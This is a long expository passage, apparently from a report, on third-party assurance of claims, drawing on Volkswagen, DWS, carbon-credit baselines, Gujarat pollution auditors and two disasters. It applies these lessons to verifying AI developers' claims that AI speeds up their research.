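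Even without a defeat device, an accurate figure could mislead. The short version of the 2014 report puts average emissions for Volkswagen's new cars in the European Union at 126 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Such figures came from official laboratory tests. The ICCT estimated that new European cars in 2014 emitted about 40 percent more on the road, largely because the test was lenient. If Volkswagen's cars were typical, they emitted around 176 grams on the road. A practitioner could have correctly confirmed the 126 grams, because the criteria called for the laboratory result, but drivers who took it for what their cars emitted would have been wrong.

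PwC continued to assure Volkswagen's nonfinancial reports after the scandal. It gave limited assurance on the report for 2017, this time under ISAE 3000 (Volkswagen, 2018). In *Sustainability Reports and the Limitations of ‘Limited’ Assurance*, Kraten (2019) found that PwC's letter on the following year's report listed eight procedures, nearly all in general terms. The only specific one was a check on how Volkswagen added up two categories of Scope 3 emissions. PwC also disclaimed responsibility to third parties in the letter, even though Volkswagen printed it in a report for the public. Deloitte's letter for Fiat Chrysler, a rival carmaker, had no such disclaimer.

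Kraten argues that letters like these give readers less information, in some respects, than a report on agreed-upon procedures, which lists each check and its result. He is right that such a report gives more detail, but it has no overall conclusion, so the better remedy is probably a limited assurance letter with a fuller summary of the work.

### DWS and the meaning of "integrated"

DWS, a fund manager that Deutsche Bank controls, told investors that it considered environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors when choosing investments. Its 2020 annual report described €459 billion, more than half of the money DWS managed, as "ESG integrated". DWS dismissed its head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, in March 2021, and she then publicly alleged that it had exaggerated. For 2021 the company used a stricter definition and reported €115 billion of "ESG assets", a 75 percent drop that did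 not require the funds to change what they owned.

In September 2023 the SEC penalised DWS's American subsidiary, which had marketed itself as a leader in ESG with specific policies for ESG research. The SEC found that the subsidiary had failed to carry out parts of those policies adequately from August 2018 until late 2021, and that it lacked procedures to ensure its public statements about ESG products were accurate. DWS paid $19 million over these findings without admitting or denying them. News reports often give the penalty as $25 million, which includes $6 million for an unrelated failure in its anti-money-laundering controls.

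Frankfurt prosecutors searched DWS's offices in May 2022, and its chief executive announced his resignation within a day. In April 2025 they fined the company €25 million over its advertising between mid-2020 and January 2023. DWS had called itself a leader in ESG and described ESG as part of its DNA, and the prosecutors concluded that neither statement matched reality. They treated the offence as negligent rather than deliberate, and DWS accepted the fine.

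Neither authority blamed an outside practitioner, but the case helps show what assurance could have achieved. A practitioner could have taken DWS's own definition, listed the funds to which the policy applied, added up their value and given a clean conclusion on €459 billion. The figure would have been right under the criteria, but investors would still not have known whether fund managers followed the policy. To find that out, a practitioner would have had to read analysts' research notes and ask how ESG factors had affected particular decisions. The claim to be a "leader" would have been even harder to check, because DWS published no criteria for it.

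A clean conclusion on the total might even have made matters worse by giving the word "integrated" more credibility. DWS had defined the word so broadly that the total fell by three quarters when the company tightened the definition. A practitioner who applied the test of relevance strictly should have objected to the original definition before counting anything.

### Missed errors and restated figures

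There are few public examples of a practitioner missing something it should have found. This is weak evidence that the work was good, because practitioners keep their files confidential and few regulators inspected assurance of sustainability reports while it was voluntary. Some of the clearest examples come from carbon credits, where a United Nations board suspended several verification firms from 2008 onwards over the quality of their checks.

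The Dutch financial markets authority, the AFM, has reviewed the first limited assurance engagements on reports under the new European rules, which nearly all large listed Dutch companies applied voluntarily for 2024. AFM's *CSRD assurance* (2026) takes a positive view of the audit firms' efforts and notes significant progress. It also urges the firms to understand the client and its processes and to tailor their procedures to the risks they have assessed, which suggests that not every firm already does so.

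Restatements, in which a company publishes a corrected version of a figure it reported earlier, can also reveal errors that outside checks missed. Amazon originally reported a carbon footprint of 68.8 million tonnes for 2023, and an outside verifier gave limited assurance on that figure. In July 2025 the company lowered it to 64.4 million and reported 68.3 million for 2024. Amazon therefore reported a 6 percent rise in emissions, whereas the original 2023 figure would have shown a fall of just under 1 percent.

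The verifier wasn't necessarily careless, since companies also restate figures when they have better data or a better method. Scope 3 emissions, which make up most of Amazon's footprint, depend heavily on both. But the case shows that a comparison between two years can be unreliable even when each year's figure has passed a check. A speedup claim is also a comparison between years. If a developer discovers in 2027 that its engineers merged 20 percent more code in 2024 than it had thought, an eightfold rise since 2024 becomes a 6.7-fold one, even if the recent data is unchanged.

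### What studies of many companies have found

Scandals are a poor guide to how well assurance works in general, because nobody reports on the thousands of engagements in which a practitioner finds a mistake and the company corrects it. Accounting researchers have therefore compared large numbers of companies with and without assurance.

*Assurance on Sustainability Reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) examined which characteristics were statistically associated with buying assurance among 2,113 companies from 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004. Companies with a greater need to make their reports credible and build their reputation were more likely to have them assured. These included larger companies and those in industries with a conspicuous effect on the environment or society, such as mining and utilities. In countries where companies traditionally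 answer to employees and the public as well as shareholders, companies that bought assurance were more likely to choose an audit firm. The study does not establish whether assured reports were more accurate than others.

*Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (Ballou, Chen, Grenier and Heitger, 2018) compared companies that published social responsibility reports with and without assurance. Those with assurance were more likely to issue restatements correcting their earlier reports. The researchers interpret this favourably, as a sign that assurance practitioners find inaccuracies in earlier reports and push companies towards better definitions and methods.

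A higher restatement rate among companies with assurance may mean that practitioners catch more errors, although each restatement also proves that an earlier figure was wrong. Suppose there are 100 companies with assurance and 100 without, and 20 in each group made an error last year. If practitioners find 12 of the errors in the first group and companies in the second find 4 on their own, the restatement rates are 12 percent and 4 percent, with 8 errors left in the first group and 16 in the second. But the same rates would result if the companies with assurance had made three times as many errors and detection were no better, so restatement counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

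The more recent *Carbon Accounting Quality*, by Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, examines emissions figures directly, using an idea from research on financial accounts. A company's emissions should move roughly in line with its business activity, so reported emissions that jump about for no visible reason are probably badly measured. By this test, companies with assurance had better data, and the improvement was not confined to those that paid for reasonable assurance. One weakness of the test is that a company that has changed how it makes things will also depart from the expected pattern.

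Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, looked instead at the level of the figures and found that companies reported higher emissions relative to their size once they had assurance. This would be expected if unchecked companies tend to leave out sources of emissions, as the dairy left out its leased plant.

### Why the comparison is difficult

All these studies are limited because companies mostly chose whether to buy assurance, and their reasons may also affect the quality of their data.

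Suppose there are 1,000 companies, half with good record-keeping and half with poor. Material errors occur in 5 percent of the good companies' reports and 25 percent of the poor ones'. Suppose also that assurance has no effect on errors, and that 400 of the good companies and 100 of the poor ones buy it. The assured group then has 20 + 25 = 45 errors among 500 companies, or 9 percent. The other group has 5 + 100 = 105, or 21 percent. Assurance appears to cut errors by more than half, but the difference comes entirely from which companies bought it.

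The bias can also make assurance look less effective than it is. If companies buy assurance because people distrust them, as the results of Simnett and colleagues suggest some do, the buyers might be 400 poor record-keepers and 100 good ones. Without assurance, their error rate would be 21 percent. Even if assurance halved that rate, it would still be 10.5 percent, slightly worse than the 9 percent among companies that bought none.

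| Who buys assurance | Effect of assurance | Error rate with assurance | Error rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good record-keepers | None | 9% | 21% |
| Mostly poor record-keepers | Removes half of all errors | 10.5% | 9% |

Researchers try to reduce the bias by comparing companies of similar size in the same industry, or by following one company before and after it gets assurance. The second approach is better because a company's habits change slowly. But a company that starts paying for assurance has often just hired a sustainability manager or replaced its spreadsheets with proper software, and either change might have caused the improvement.

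Compulsory assurance offers a cleaner test because companies have less choice about whether to obtain it. California may provide such a test when its requirement starts in 2027, if the law survives in court. Researchers could compare how much the figures change at companies that obtain assurance only because of the law with how much they change at companies that already had it. If the figures change mainly in the first group, assurance is a likely reason.

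For now, the evidence moderately favours the view that assurance, even limited assurance, improves routine figures such as fuel use and emissions. This evidence has little bearing on fraud. A company that rigs its instruments will produce smooth, plausible data that would score well on the measure in *Carbon Accounting Quality*. Volkswagen's cars had passed the laboratory test, and the company never had to restate the average that came from it.

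### Who picks the speedup figures to check

Volkswagen chose which indicators PwC would examine, and an AI developer would have the same choice. It would naturally offer the practitioner the best-documented of its many figures on research speed. This could mislead readers even if nobody intended to deceive them, because the figures that are easiest to check are not the ones readers care about most.

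A developer could obtain reasonable assurance on an eightfold rise in merged code and publish the practitioner's report in a document headlined "Our research now moves four times as fast". ISAE 3000 would require the practitioner to read the rest of the document for material inconsistencies with the assured figure. The headline wouldn't count as one, because the rise in merged code doesn't contradict it, even though it doesn't support it either. If the headline appeared in a blog post or an interview instead, the practitioner wouldn't have to read it.

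The dairy always wants its emissions to look low, but an AI developer may want a high speedup to impress investors and a low one to stay below a threshold in its safety policy. Readers therefore can't assume that the omitted figures were the unflattering ones. Suppose a developer tracks five indicators of its pace of progress relative to an earlier period, with values of 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.9. If it submits only the three lowest, a practitioner can confirm all three, and their average is just under 1.5. The average of all five is 1.94, and two of them exceed a threshold of 2.

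A practitioner needs to know what the company left out to judge whether a partial engagement would mislead users. As with the dairy's leased plant, the remedy is to start from a complete list. The developer could list every speedup indicator that its managers or safety staff use, and the practitioner could check the list against internal presentations and board papers. The published report would then show whether each indicator had reasonable, limited or no assurance. Better still, the people who rely on the claim, such as a regulator, could decide which figures need checking before anyone knows the results.

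Outsiders caught Volkswagen because they could test its cars without its permission. The West Virginia engineers chose the roads, and CARB later changed the laboratory sequence so that the cars' software would not recognise it. Nobody outside an AI developer can test its research process without its permission. A practitioner would have to secure comparable freedom in the contract, including the right to choose, after the work was finished, which teams and weeks to examine. Otherwise the developer could prepare for the measurement or steer the practitioner towards teams whose results suited it. Staff can distort a sample even if the developer plans nothing, as METR found when participants in its second trial held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

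## Claims measured against what would have happened otherwise

The dairy's emissions total is based on the gas its boilers burned, which a practitioner can check against invoices and meter readings. Suppose the dairy also announces that new boilers saved 4,000 tonnes last year. It calculated this by subtracting its actual emissions from what the old boilers would have emitted, which no meter recorded because the old boilers were no longer running.

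A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Every speedup claim depends on one, because "four times as fast" means four times as fast as the same research would have gone without AI. Carbon credits are the closest precedent. For about two decades, companies have sold credits based on such baselines, and outside firms have checked them. Researchers have since tested many of the results.

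### How a forest earns credits

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Many come from REDD+ projects (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), which protect tropical forest by, for example, running patrols or helping local people farm without clearing more land. Verra, a private American organisation, is the largest certifier.

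Under the rules behind most of the forest credits sold so far, the project's developer began by choosing a reference area, a stretch of unprotected forest that supposedly faced similar threats. It measured from satellite images how fast people had been clearing that area, and used the result to predict how much of the project's own forest they would clear without protection. This prediction was the baseline, and it usually stood for ten years. An accredited auditing firm then validated the plan by checking it against one of Verra's approved methods. Later, the developer measured how much forest the project had actually lost, and an accredited firm verified the measurements. Verra issued credits for the difference:

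credits = (predicted loss − observed loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare

The rules also deduct some credits, for example for clearing that simply moves next door.

A hypothetical project protects 100,000 hectares of forest. The forest in its reference area, which is near a road, has been shrinking by 1 percent a year, so the developer predicts that the project's forest will lose 1,000 hectares a year. It actually loses 300. At 400 tonnes per hectare, the developer earns (1,000 − 300) × 400 = 280,000 credits. But the project's forest is a day's travel from any road, and equally remote forests with no protection also lost 0.3 percent that year, so the project saved nothing. The developer earned all 280,000 credits because the baseline overstated the expected loss, even though the satellite images, the tree measurements and the history of the reference area are all correct.

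A small error in a baseline can cause a large error in the estimated effect, and the smaller the real effect, the larger the percentage error. If the dairy overstates its gas use by 10 percent, its emissions figure is 10 percent too high. But suppose the project's forest lost 300 hectares and would have lost 400 without protection, so the project saved 100. A baseline 10 percent too high, at 440 hectares, puts the saving at 140, which is 40 percent too high.

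A verifier could follow the rules and still approve these credits. According to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), Verra did not require developers to go back and estimate a project's effect from what had since happened in comparable forests. Thales West, a researcher who had developed and audited REDD+ projects, thought developers should do this.

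### Comparing the predictions with real forests

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of unprotected areas that matched the project's deforestation before it began. For example, if a project's forest had been losing 0.4 percent a year, they might give a 60 percent weight to an area losing 0.2 percent and a 40 percent weight to one losing 0.7 percent. If those areas later lose 0.3 and 0.5 percent, the blend loses 0.38 percent. A project that loses 0.30 percent has saved 0.08 percent of its forest a year, whatever its developer predicted. The researchers tested each blend on years before the project started and discarded sites where it fitted badly.

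*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, the final version published in *Science*, covers 26 project sites in six countries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that only eight showed any evidence of reduced deforestation. Under the developers' baselines, the 18 projects with enough public data would have generated up to 89 million credits by 2020. Sven Wunder, one of the researchers, wrote for the forestry research centre CIFOR that only 5.4 million of these, or 6.1 percent, probably represented real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

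*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) also covers other kinds of credit. It combined 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that used experiments or a credible comparison, and drew on 51 more studies of similar work that earned no credits. The assessment covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued, and estimated that 812 million of them did not represent real reductions. The share that did was 68 percent for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant factories, 25 percent for avoided deforestation, 11 percent for efficient cookstoves, and zero for Chinese wind farms and American forest management. The zeros reflect a somewhat strict method, because the researchers counted any effect that was not statistically significant as no effect.

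The reasons varied. Chinese wind farms with carbon credits looked no less profitable than those built without credits, so investors would probably have built them anyway. American forest owners earned credits for storing more carbon than the regional average, but they had already logged the enrolled land less than average for decades. In a randomised trial of one cookstove project in India, 96 households with a new stove used about as much firewood as 91 without one, and many kept using their old stove as well.

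Probst and colleagues also found that estimates for a single project can be unreliable. Two research teams had studied the same 26 forest projects. One estimated that 10.5 percent of the credits represented real emissions reductions and the other 18.5 percent, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated (r = 0.4). Both teams found that far too many credits had been issued overall. A buyer can reduce the uncertainty by spreading purchases over many projects, but a reader assessing one developer's speedup claim has no similar option.

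### Objections to the studies

Verra questioned West's method but accepted that its rules could be improved, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). Others in the industry complained that the independent studies contradicted each other, relied on global satellite maps that missed deforestation, and ignored local threats.

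In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested the first two complaints by combining six evaluations of 44 projects. When estimates were averaged across the evaluations, 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but only 12 of the reductions were statistically significant, which weakens the result as a rebuttal of West. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported, although three had claimed too little. Nine large projects accounted for much of the excess, and without them the ratio was about 4.

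The evidence went against the complaint about satellite maps. Within 36 projects, the global map showed a median forest loss of 0.26 percent a year, compared with the 0.17 percent developers had reported. The researchers could not run the same test on reference areas because developers rarely published the losses there.

For 17 projects they also worked out where the excess came from. The developers claimed to have avoided a median loss of 0.95 percent of the forest a year, compared with 0.18 percent in the independent estimates. The researchers started from the independent estimate and substituted the developers' inputs in turn:

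- with the developers' measurements of loss inside the projects, the estimate rose only to 0.20 percent;
- with the developers' reference areas in place of matched forests, it rose to 0.64 percent;
- after an adjustment for the developers' maps, which also seemed to detect less loss in the reference areas, it fell to 0.35 percent.

The researchers attributed the remaining gap, from 0.35 to 0.95 percent, to the models that developers used to predict future clearing. The sample is small and the split is uncertain, but the measured loss inside the projects, which a verifier can check most easily, explained only about 2 percent of the excess, and poor comparisons explained much more. One Peruvian project's forest was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, the researchers' measure of remoteness, while its reference area was 13.8 hours from healthcare and had already lost more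 of its trees.

The complaint about local threats is harder to dismiss. If developers deliberately protected forests that were in unusual danger, perhaps because of a land dispute that no global dataset records, then the matched forests were safer and the studies underestimated what the projects achieved. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) examined how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to justify the projects' claims, compared with remoteness, the strongest known influence. The 23 projects they studied had together claimed 3.9 times the estimated effect. Five projects' claims were justified without any hidden factor, and a factor as strong as remoteness would justify five more. A factor three times as strong as remoteness would still leave six projects with inflated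 claims, and nobody has identified one that strong.

West and several of the other critics worked together on some of these papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. But *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers 52 projects in 12 countries and reports larger benefits than earlier studies did, yet fewer than a fifth of the projects met their targets. There is a strong case that developers received far too many credits overall, but that doesn't mean the forests would have been better off without the projects, as Julia Jones, who worked on the Swinfield and Guizar-Coutiño papers, points out in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

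### New rules for baselines

In November 2023 Verra published a new method, VM0048, under which developers no longer set their own baselines. Independent data providers now predict deforestation for a whole country or state, map where it is most likely, and assign each project a share of the total. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), from the carbon-credit rating firm Calyx Global, compares this to dividing a single pie. A developer can no longer inflate its share by picking a convenient reference area. The baselines last six years instead of ten.

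Progress has been slow. In April 2026, Calyx Global counted 97 existing projects that would have to switch, but found finished maps for only Peru and five Brazilian states. Nobody had yet received credits under the new method, although the market's main standards body, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, had already approved it (Fastmarkets, *ACR’s ARR methodology approved under ICVCM’s CCPs*). Verra has since released maps for more places (*REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*). Calyx Global expected 15 established Brazilian projects to earn about 40 percent fewer credits on average. Some developers asked for verification early enough to use their old baselines one more time.

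The new baselines are still predictions based on past deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues note that in places without projects, such predictions have differed from later losses by as much as 100 percent. They want Verra to issue credits only after comparing a project with similar forests over the same years. Verra already accepts a version of this for forest management. Verra (2025) reported the first specially labelled credits under a method that takes its baseline from matched plots and updates it with new measurements. The matching still requires judgement, but the developer no longer has to predict the baseline.

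### Research without AI

A speedup claim has the same structure as a forest credit, with division instead of subtraction:

speedup = actual pace of research ÷ pace of research without AI

A forest developer gains from a baseline that is too high. In a claim that AI speeds up research, a baseline that is too low exaggerates AI's effect, and one that is too high hides it.

Suppose a lab's models improved by 10 points on some index in 2024 and by 20 in 2026. Between those years the lab also hired more people, bought more chips and found a better way to train models, and these changes alone would have raised the pace to 16 points a year. AI therefore made research 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25 times as fast. If the lab used its 2024 pace as the baseline, it would claim that AI had doubled its pace. It would be crediting AI with the effect of the other changes, just as the forest developer credited its patrols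 with the effect of distance from the road.

It is also unclear how to divide the credit between AI and the other changes. In this example, the other changes made research 1.6 times as fast and AI made it 1.25 times as fast, so together they doubled its pace. If we add AI last, the pace rises from 16 to 20 points, so AI contributed 4 of the 10 extra points. If we add it first, the pace rises from 10 to 12.5, so AI contributed 2.5. Both calculations are right, so AI can be said to have caused either 40 or 25 percent of the acceleration, and only an agreed rule can settle which figure to publish.

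"Without AI" also needs a definition, because each possible comparison gives a different speedup. If Anthropic's engineers lost their AI tools tomorrow, they would have to maintain a large body of code that Claude wrote, and might work more slowly than they did in 2023. If they had never had the tools, the company would probably have hired more programmers. The comparison could also be with the tools of some past year, which would show what later models added.

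### Four ways to estimate the baseline

**The company's earlier trend** is the easiest baseline to calculate, but also the most affected by other changes at the company. In Brazil, the government brought deforestation down sharply after 2004, and West and colleagues believe that forest projects with baselines from earlier years probably took credit for some of that fall. A speedup measured against a past trend can likewise include gains that came from new chips. It can also understate AI's effect, since a trend from 2024 or 2025 already includes some help from AI. Anthropic's own ratios ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 depending on the period chosen.

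**Other developers.** A rival can serve as the comparison, as a matched forest does for a REDD+ project, because industry-wide changes such as better chips affect both companies. But every leading AI developer uses AI, so none can stand in for a company without it, whereas West could choose from many forests without a REDD+ project. If a company's pace doubles from 10 points to 20 while its rivals' rises from 10 to 15, the comparison gives a speedup of 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33. If AI caused the whole rise at every company, the true speedup is 2. Rivals also copy each other's methods, so one company's gains from AI soon spread to the companies it is compared with. There are also too few leading developers to blend into a good match.

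Comparing heavy and light users of AI within one company avoids some of these problems but brings back the problem with American forest owners, because the heavy users may have been faster researchers to begin with.

A company can choose at random which tasks staff do with AI, so that differences in skill and difficulty even out over enough tasks. This method, which METR's trials used, gives the cleanest comparison, but it measures AI's effect only on the tasks in the trial, not on research as a whole. Staff working without AI would still benefit from tools and code that AI built earlier, so the trial would understate how useful AI is. People may also avoid working without AI, as they did in METR's second trial. Randomising whole teams for several months would capture more of the research process, but few companies would accept the cost.

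A company can ask its staff what they would have done without AI. Staff know details that no dataset contains, including which projects they would have dropped. But they have to imagine the baseline, and METR's first trial showed how badly skilled programmers can do that. Cookstove projects relied on similar surveys, and Probst and colleagues warn that households may give the answers they think the project developer wants. The cookstove method with the lowest risk of inflated credits measured fuel use directly. A company could measure how much its staff use an AI tool, but not the work they would have done without it.

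### What a practitioner could check

Each of these baselines combines records with an assumption about cause.

| Baseline | What a practitioner can check | What remains a causal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | Test scores, dates, headcount, chips in use, and whether the company fixed the period in advance | How fast the larger company would have progressed without AI |
| Other developers | Published scores and release dates | Whether the rivals are comparable, and how much AI helped them |
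| Randomised tasks | The random assignment, the recorded times and who dropped out | Whether the result applies to other work and to research as a whole |
| Staff judgement | The questions, the choice of respondents and the calculation | Whether staff can tell how they would have worked without AI |

A practitioner could give a clean conclusion on the claim that "the company's models improved twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024, by the published method". The claim that "AI doubled the pace of research" also requires a judgement about how fast research would have gone without AI. METR had to make such a judgement in October 2026, when it estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance might make an independent estimate, as West did for forests using satellite images. For AI research, though, they would need the company's internal records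 and would still have to choose a baseline.

The practitioner can at least show how much depends on the assumption, as Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues did with hidden threats to forests. Suppose a lab's research runs 2.4 times as fast as in the baseline period, and the lab wants to know whether AI alone has doubled its speed. AI's contribution would be exactly 2 if other changes had sped up research by a factor of 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2. If research speed grows with computing power to the power 0.45, as Redwood Research assumed, 50 percent more computing power would be enough to do that, because 1.5^0.45 ≈ 1.2. With five times the baseline computing power, AI's contribution would fall to about 1.16.

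Purchase records and usage logs would show whether the lab's computing power had grown by half or fivefold, but not whether 0.45 is the right exponent or whether the earlier pace already depended on a growing supply of chips. If it did, only chip growth beyond the earlier trend should count. A developer could publish the result under several exponents, with chip growth counted both ways. If AI's contribution stayed above 2 in every case, readers would have much better reason to believe the claim than if they saw only a single ratio.

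## Who appoints, pays and checks the practitioner

In most assurance engagements, the company that publishes the figures also picks the practitioner, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else next time. A practitioner who hopes for next year's contract therefore has a reason to favour the client on matters of judgement, such as the choice of baseline and how hard to press the client about it.

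### Independence in fact and in appearance

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's global ethics code, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means that practitioners reach their conclusions free of influences that would compromise their judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would not suspect such influences. Nobody can observe a practitioner's state of mind, so most of the detailed rules deal with circumstances. For example, if a practitioner's sister runs a dairy, the dairy's bank can't tell whether the practitioner is assessing it fairly.

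The code names five threats, each of which could arise at the dairy:

- **Self-interest:** the dairy provides a third of the practitioner's income.
- **Self-review:** the practitioner built the emissions spreadsheet that it now has to check.
- **Advocacy:** the practitioner has been promoting the dairy's environmental record to lenders.
- **Familiarity:** the same person has visited the plants for twelve years and is friends with the manager.
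- **Intimidation:** the dairy hints that it will change firms if the practitioner insists on counting the leased plant.

A practitioner who finds a threat must remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards, or turn down the work. The code bans some arrangements outright, such as owning shares in the client. For audits of listed companies, it also requires the firm to add safeguards once a client has supplied more than 15 percent of its fees for two years in a row, and the lead partner to hand over after seven years.

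In January 2025 the IESBA issued separate ethics standards for sustainability assurance, for both accountants and other practitioners. They take effect alongside ISSA 5000 in December 2026, except for the rules on work at other companies in the client's value chain, which take effect in July 2028.

These standards probably won't apply to a speedup claim, for the same reason that ISSA 5000 won't. An accountant who checked such a claim under ISAE 3000 would follow an older part of the code, which lists the same five threats. An AI evaluator that doesn't claim to follow ISAE 3000 has no such obligations and can decide for itself which relationships to avoid or disclose.

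### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these threats change what practitioners report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

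The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false readings. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

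Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
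- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

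Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 percent, according to Duflo and colleagues' research summary. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about four fifths.

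Pollution readings were also closer to the back-checks under the new rules. Auditors under the old rules reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings normally vary) below what the back-checks found. Auditors under the new rules reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher relative to the back-checks, which closed between half and 70 percent of the gap.

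About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed 408 plants and found that average pollution under the new rules had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

### Which part of the package worked?

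Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the study is good evidence that the package as a whole caused the improvement. It also helps rule out the possibility that the new system just attracted more honest people. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared each firm's work under one set with its work under the other.

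The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further, but this comparison was not randomised, and by then the auditors also had a year's experience of back-checks.

The researchers argue that each change depended on the others to work. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take bribes. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts business even with occasional checks on the readings. Random assignment alone fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The old system does show that a three-year limit per client and the threat of losing a certificate were not enough.

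Auditors booked their visits in advance, which complicates the figures on false reports. A plant could run its filters properly on the day and switch them off afterwards, in which case an honest auditor would have reported less pollution than an unannounced back-check found. This could account for some of the gap under the old rules, but it hardly explains the readings that bunched just under the limit, and plants under the new rules had at least as much reason to run their filters only for the visit.

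Gujarat's regulator went on to write random assignment into its audit rules in 2015. It is harder to judge how well the result would transfer to research speed. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas with the same instrument. But two evaluators estimating how fast a lab would have worked without AI may disagree because one is biased, or because they made different but defensible assumptions. A bonus for matching the second evaluator would then reward conformity as much as accuracy.

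### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a mining-waste dam collapsed near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil, and killed 270 people. It was part of an iron ore mine owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Four months earlier, engineers at the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had signed a declaration that the dam was stable. Vale needed such a declaration to keep the dam in operation, and it had chosen and paid the firm that signed it.

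The engineers had calculated the dam's factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is about to fail. They calculated a factor of 1.09 for the kind of failure that later happened, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Specialists whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3.

Brazilian investigators also found a May 2018 email in which one of the engineers predicted that Vale would push them up against the wall and ask whether they would sign if the dam failed the test. This closely matches what the code calls an intimidation threat. The subsidiary also sold Vale consulting work on its dams, which created a self-interest threat.

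In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The case moved to the federal courts, where a judge accepted the charges in January 2023. The court scheduled hearings from February 2026 to May 2027, so a verdict is unlikely before they end. The town and relatives of the dead have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where it is based. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says the declaration complied with Brazilian rules.

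The people who signed already had the worrying number, so better measurement would not have helped much. An engineer Vale could not choose or dismiss would have found it easier to refuse to sign.

### The factory in Karachi

A fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers on 11 September 2012. Many were trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks earlier, the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety.

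RINA, an Italian company, issued the certificate but had left the factory visit to a Pakistani subcontractor, so it knew only what the subcontractor had told it. Bars and locked doors are easy to see, so the inspectors either missed obvious hazards, visited on a day when managers had opened the doors, or failed to report what they saw. Each possibility implies a different fault, and only the last clearly concerns independence.

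The court cases have mostly concerned other parties. In 2020 a Karachi court found that the fire was arson, linked to an extortion demand, and sentenced two men to death. The provincial high court upheld those sentences in 2023. The arson does not explain why so many people could not get out. Survivors and relatives sued KiK, the German retailer that bought most of the factory's clothes, but a court in Dortmund dismissed the case in 2019 because they had filed it too late. They also brought a complaint against RINA before an Italian government office that mediates such disputes. The mediation produced a draft agreement, which RINA declined to sign.

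RINA could still have relied on the same subcontractor and the same report if an independent fund had paid it. An unannounced second visit by someone else would have been more useful. In both disasters, the problems came to light because people died, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often certificates are wrong.

### What predicts a factory auditor's findings

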